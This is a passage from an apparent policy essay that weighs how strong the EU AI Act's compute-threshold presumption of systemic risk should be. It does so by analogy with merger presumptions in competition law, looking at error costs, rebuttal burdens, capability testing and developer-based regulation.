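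He also points out that an authority using a conclusive presumption may never discover that the presumption is wrong, because it hears no contrary evidence.

### Blocking a merger and regulating a model

A successful merger case usually stops the merger, so a false positive destroys all of the merger's benefits. If a compute threshold wrongly covers an AI model, the provider can still train and sell it, but has to pay for evaluations, risk assessments and security that the model may not need. The loss from a false positive, L_over, is therefore much smaller for AI models than for mergers.

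L_miss is smaller too, because it includes only the harm that the duties would have prevented. Blocking a merger prevents all the harm it would have done, whereas a regulated model can still cause a disaster. If a developer would have tested its model thoroughly anyway, failing to regulate it adds little harm. Whether the ratio of L_miss to L_over is higher or lower than for a ban therefore depends on what share of the expected harm the duties prevent and what share of the benefits they sacrifice. If they prevent 10% of the harm and sacrifice 1% of the benefits, the ratio is ten times what it would be for a ban. If the duties are mostly paperwork, the ratio could be lower than for a ban.

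On balance, this difference favours a stronger presumption for AI models, as long as the duties do some good. The difference would matter less if classification could keep a model off the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If a compute presumption led to such a decision, the developer would need rebuttal rights closer to those of merging companies.

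### Harms that are hard to measure

Merger retrospectives let economists estimate L_miss and check how many of the mergers presumed harmful actually were. Estimating how much harm the AI Act's duties prevent is far harder. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) contrasts systemic risk in finance, which is well documented because of the 2008 crisis, with the systemic risks of AI models, which are still "speculative" and "diffuse".

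It would take a long time to show from a good record that the risk is low. If 100 models were in use for a year without a disaster, the annual risk per model could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Showing from the record alone that AI models carry a risk that low would take about 30,000 years of use without a disaster, added up across comparable models.

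This uncertainty affects which rule is best. Suppose, for illustration, that the duties cost €2 million per model and a disaster would cost €10 billion. If the duties reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, a miss costs €10 million on average, five times as much as an over-inclusion. In the example with 40 models, a rebuttable presumption would then be best. If the reduction is a full percentage point, the ratio is 50 and a conclusive presumption would be best. If the reduction is 0.001 points, the ratio is 0.05 and there should be no presumption. Nobody can currently rule out any of these three reductions.

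In its contribution to the OECD roundtable, the industry group Business at OECD argued that the predictions behind a presumption should come mainly from significant legal, economic and practical experience. That standard suggests caution about the AI Act's presumption, because there is little such experience with harm from AI models. But the Act presumes capability, which developers and regulators can test, and experience with how compute relates to capability is accumulating quickly.

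The difficulty of measuring harm therefore favours a strong presumption against the argument that a highly capable model is nevertheless safe. Salop's reasoning suggests that an authority should treat the presumption as conclusive if the available evidence is very unreliable. The Commission comes close to this when it refuses to consider safety measures as a rebuttal. However, the same reasoning does not support placing a heavy burden on providers that want to show their model is mediocre.

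### A measure that goes out of date

American agencies are again using an HHI level from 1982, but within three years the largest training runs have grown far beyond the AI Act's compute threshold.

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that 22 new models crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 14 of them within a factor of ten of the largest training run. For 2028 the figures are 48 and 15. We assume here that the models within that range are the ones with high-impact capabilities. By the break-even formula, a conclusive presumption was then worthwhile in 2025 if a miss did more than 8 / 14 = 0.57 times as much harm as an over-inclusion. In 2028 a miss would have to do more than 33 / 15 = 2.2 times as much harm.

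Compute is also becoming a less reliable sign of capability. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that progress through larger pre-training runs was ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on that progress.

Competition authorities have a milder version of this problem. Egypt's delegates warned in their contribution to the OECD roundtable that fixed structural criteria can lead to false conclusions in markets where technology changes rapidly. American courts made rebuttal easier when economists became less confident about the link between concentration and prices, but they took from 1963 to 1990 to drop the "clearly showing" standard. A compute threshold can lose as much accuracy in a few years. This favours weakening the presumption the longer the threshold stays unchanged. The Commission could do this by asking for less evidence from providers just above an old threshold.

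### Counting operations and defining markets

Using training compute mostly avoids the disputes over market definition that arise in merger cases. Providers and the Commission can disagree about synthetic data or a 30% margin of error, but these disagreements matter only for models near the threshold. In a merger case, a different market definition can change a firm's market share from 60% to 10%.

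*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several advantages of compute, including that it is objective and that others can verify it after training. Providers can plan around it, and the Commission rarely has to litigate over it. This favours a somewhat stronger presumption, because fewer models will be above the threshold by mistake.

An exact count of operations does not justify a heavy burden of rebuttal, because it does not show how closely operations track capability. In *Baker Hughes*, the D.C. Circuit thought that a presumption the government could establish with simple statistics should also be fairly easy to rebut. Multiplying parameters by tokens to estimate compute is simpler still.

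### Who has the evidence, and when

Hovenkamp and Shapiro regard considerable uncertainty as normal in merger cases, since neither side can observe the market that the merger would create. A finished AI model can't be observed before training ends either, but after that the provider can test the model itself and the Commission can repeat the tests. The evidence should therefore be better than anything merging companies can offer, and by Salop's reasoning, better evidence deserves more weight against the presumption.

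There is therefore a good case for a strong presumption before training, when the provider has only forecasts, and a weaker one once both sides have test results. The current rules do not make this distinction, and an early rebuttal may fail for lack of evidence that would exist six months later.

Providers also know far more than the Commission about how they built their models. Merging companies have a similar advantage, but their customers and competitors know the market too and can testify about it. Salop observes that courts sometimes create a presumption to "smoke out" evidence that only one side has. He cites a 1944 California case in which a patient could not know which of several medical staff had injured him. The court required the staff to explain their conduct, although by one account any particular doctor was only 20% likely to have been negligent.

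The same reasoning supports shifting the burden of production to AI providers, which means requiring them to produce evidence, even if fewer than half of the models above the compute threshold have high-impact capabilities. Once a provider has given the Commission its results and access to the model, there is less reason to make it bear the burden of persuasion as well.

### Testing capabilities directly

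If regulators care about capabilities, they could test for them instead of using compute. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better indicator of risk than training compute, and easier to assess than risk itself. They would make capability tests a key trigger for additional safety measures. A model like DeepSeek's R1, which the compute presumption misses, would then be subject to the same rules as larger models with similar test results.

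The main objection to a purely capability-based rule is that a developer can only test a model once it exists. By then, the developer may have stored the weights insecurely for months or used the model internally. Such a rule also has to apply to every developer, including those whose models are obviously far behind, unless a cheaper measure determines who has to run the tests.

Koessler and colleagues would therefore keep compute as an initial filter. In the illustrative example, suppose that every model above the line must be tested and that testing one costs a fifth of L_over. Testing all 40 then costs 8 × L_over. If the tests are as accurate as the rebuttals were, 5 weak models remain subject to the full duties and 1.5 capable ones escape them, so the total loss is 13 × L_over + 1.5 × L_miss. This is better than a conclusive presumption if L_miss is less than 8 × L_over.

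Testing every model that crosses the threshold costs more than the rebuttal system did in the table, but the table left out the cost of the procedure. Testing also does not depend on which providers have the money or inclination to argue. One of Carey's criticisms is that the AI Act abandons the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk by dividing models into those with systemic risk and those without. A testing stage would address this, because a model that crossed the threshold would at first have to meet only one fairly cheap duty.

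Defining the trigger as a level of risk would be more principled in theory, because the duties are meant to reduce risk. But Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this, and worry that developers would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest using risk mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger safety measures.

### Regulating developers instead of models

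*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for Ball's proposal to regulate large developers. Such a rule would not need a new classification every time a company trained a model. It could also cover company-wide matters, such as security and the use of unreleased models.

Competition law has already moved in this direction for digital platforms. The EU has the Digital Markets Act, and since 2021 a German rule has let the country's competition authority prohibit certain practices by companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". According to Germany's contribution to the OECD roundtable, the authority can intervene even in markets that the company does not yet dominate.

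The main objection is that a company's size may be no better than compute at identifying dangerous models. Rules based on size would cover a large company even if all its models were mediocre. That may be tolerable, since a company that spends billions on AI can afford a safety department. But the rules could also miss a small company that built a dangerous model with an unusually efficient method. This error is more serious, and it becomes more likely as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

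A developer-based rule also needs a threshold. An article on Lawfare, a legal website, discusses a proposal under consideration in the US government for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers. Someone would have to decide which companies count as frontier developers, and California's law already defines them partly by whether they have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.
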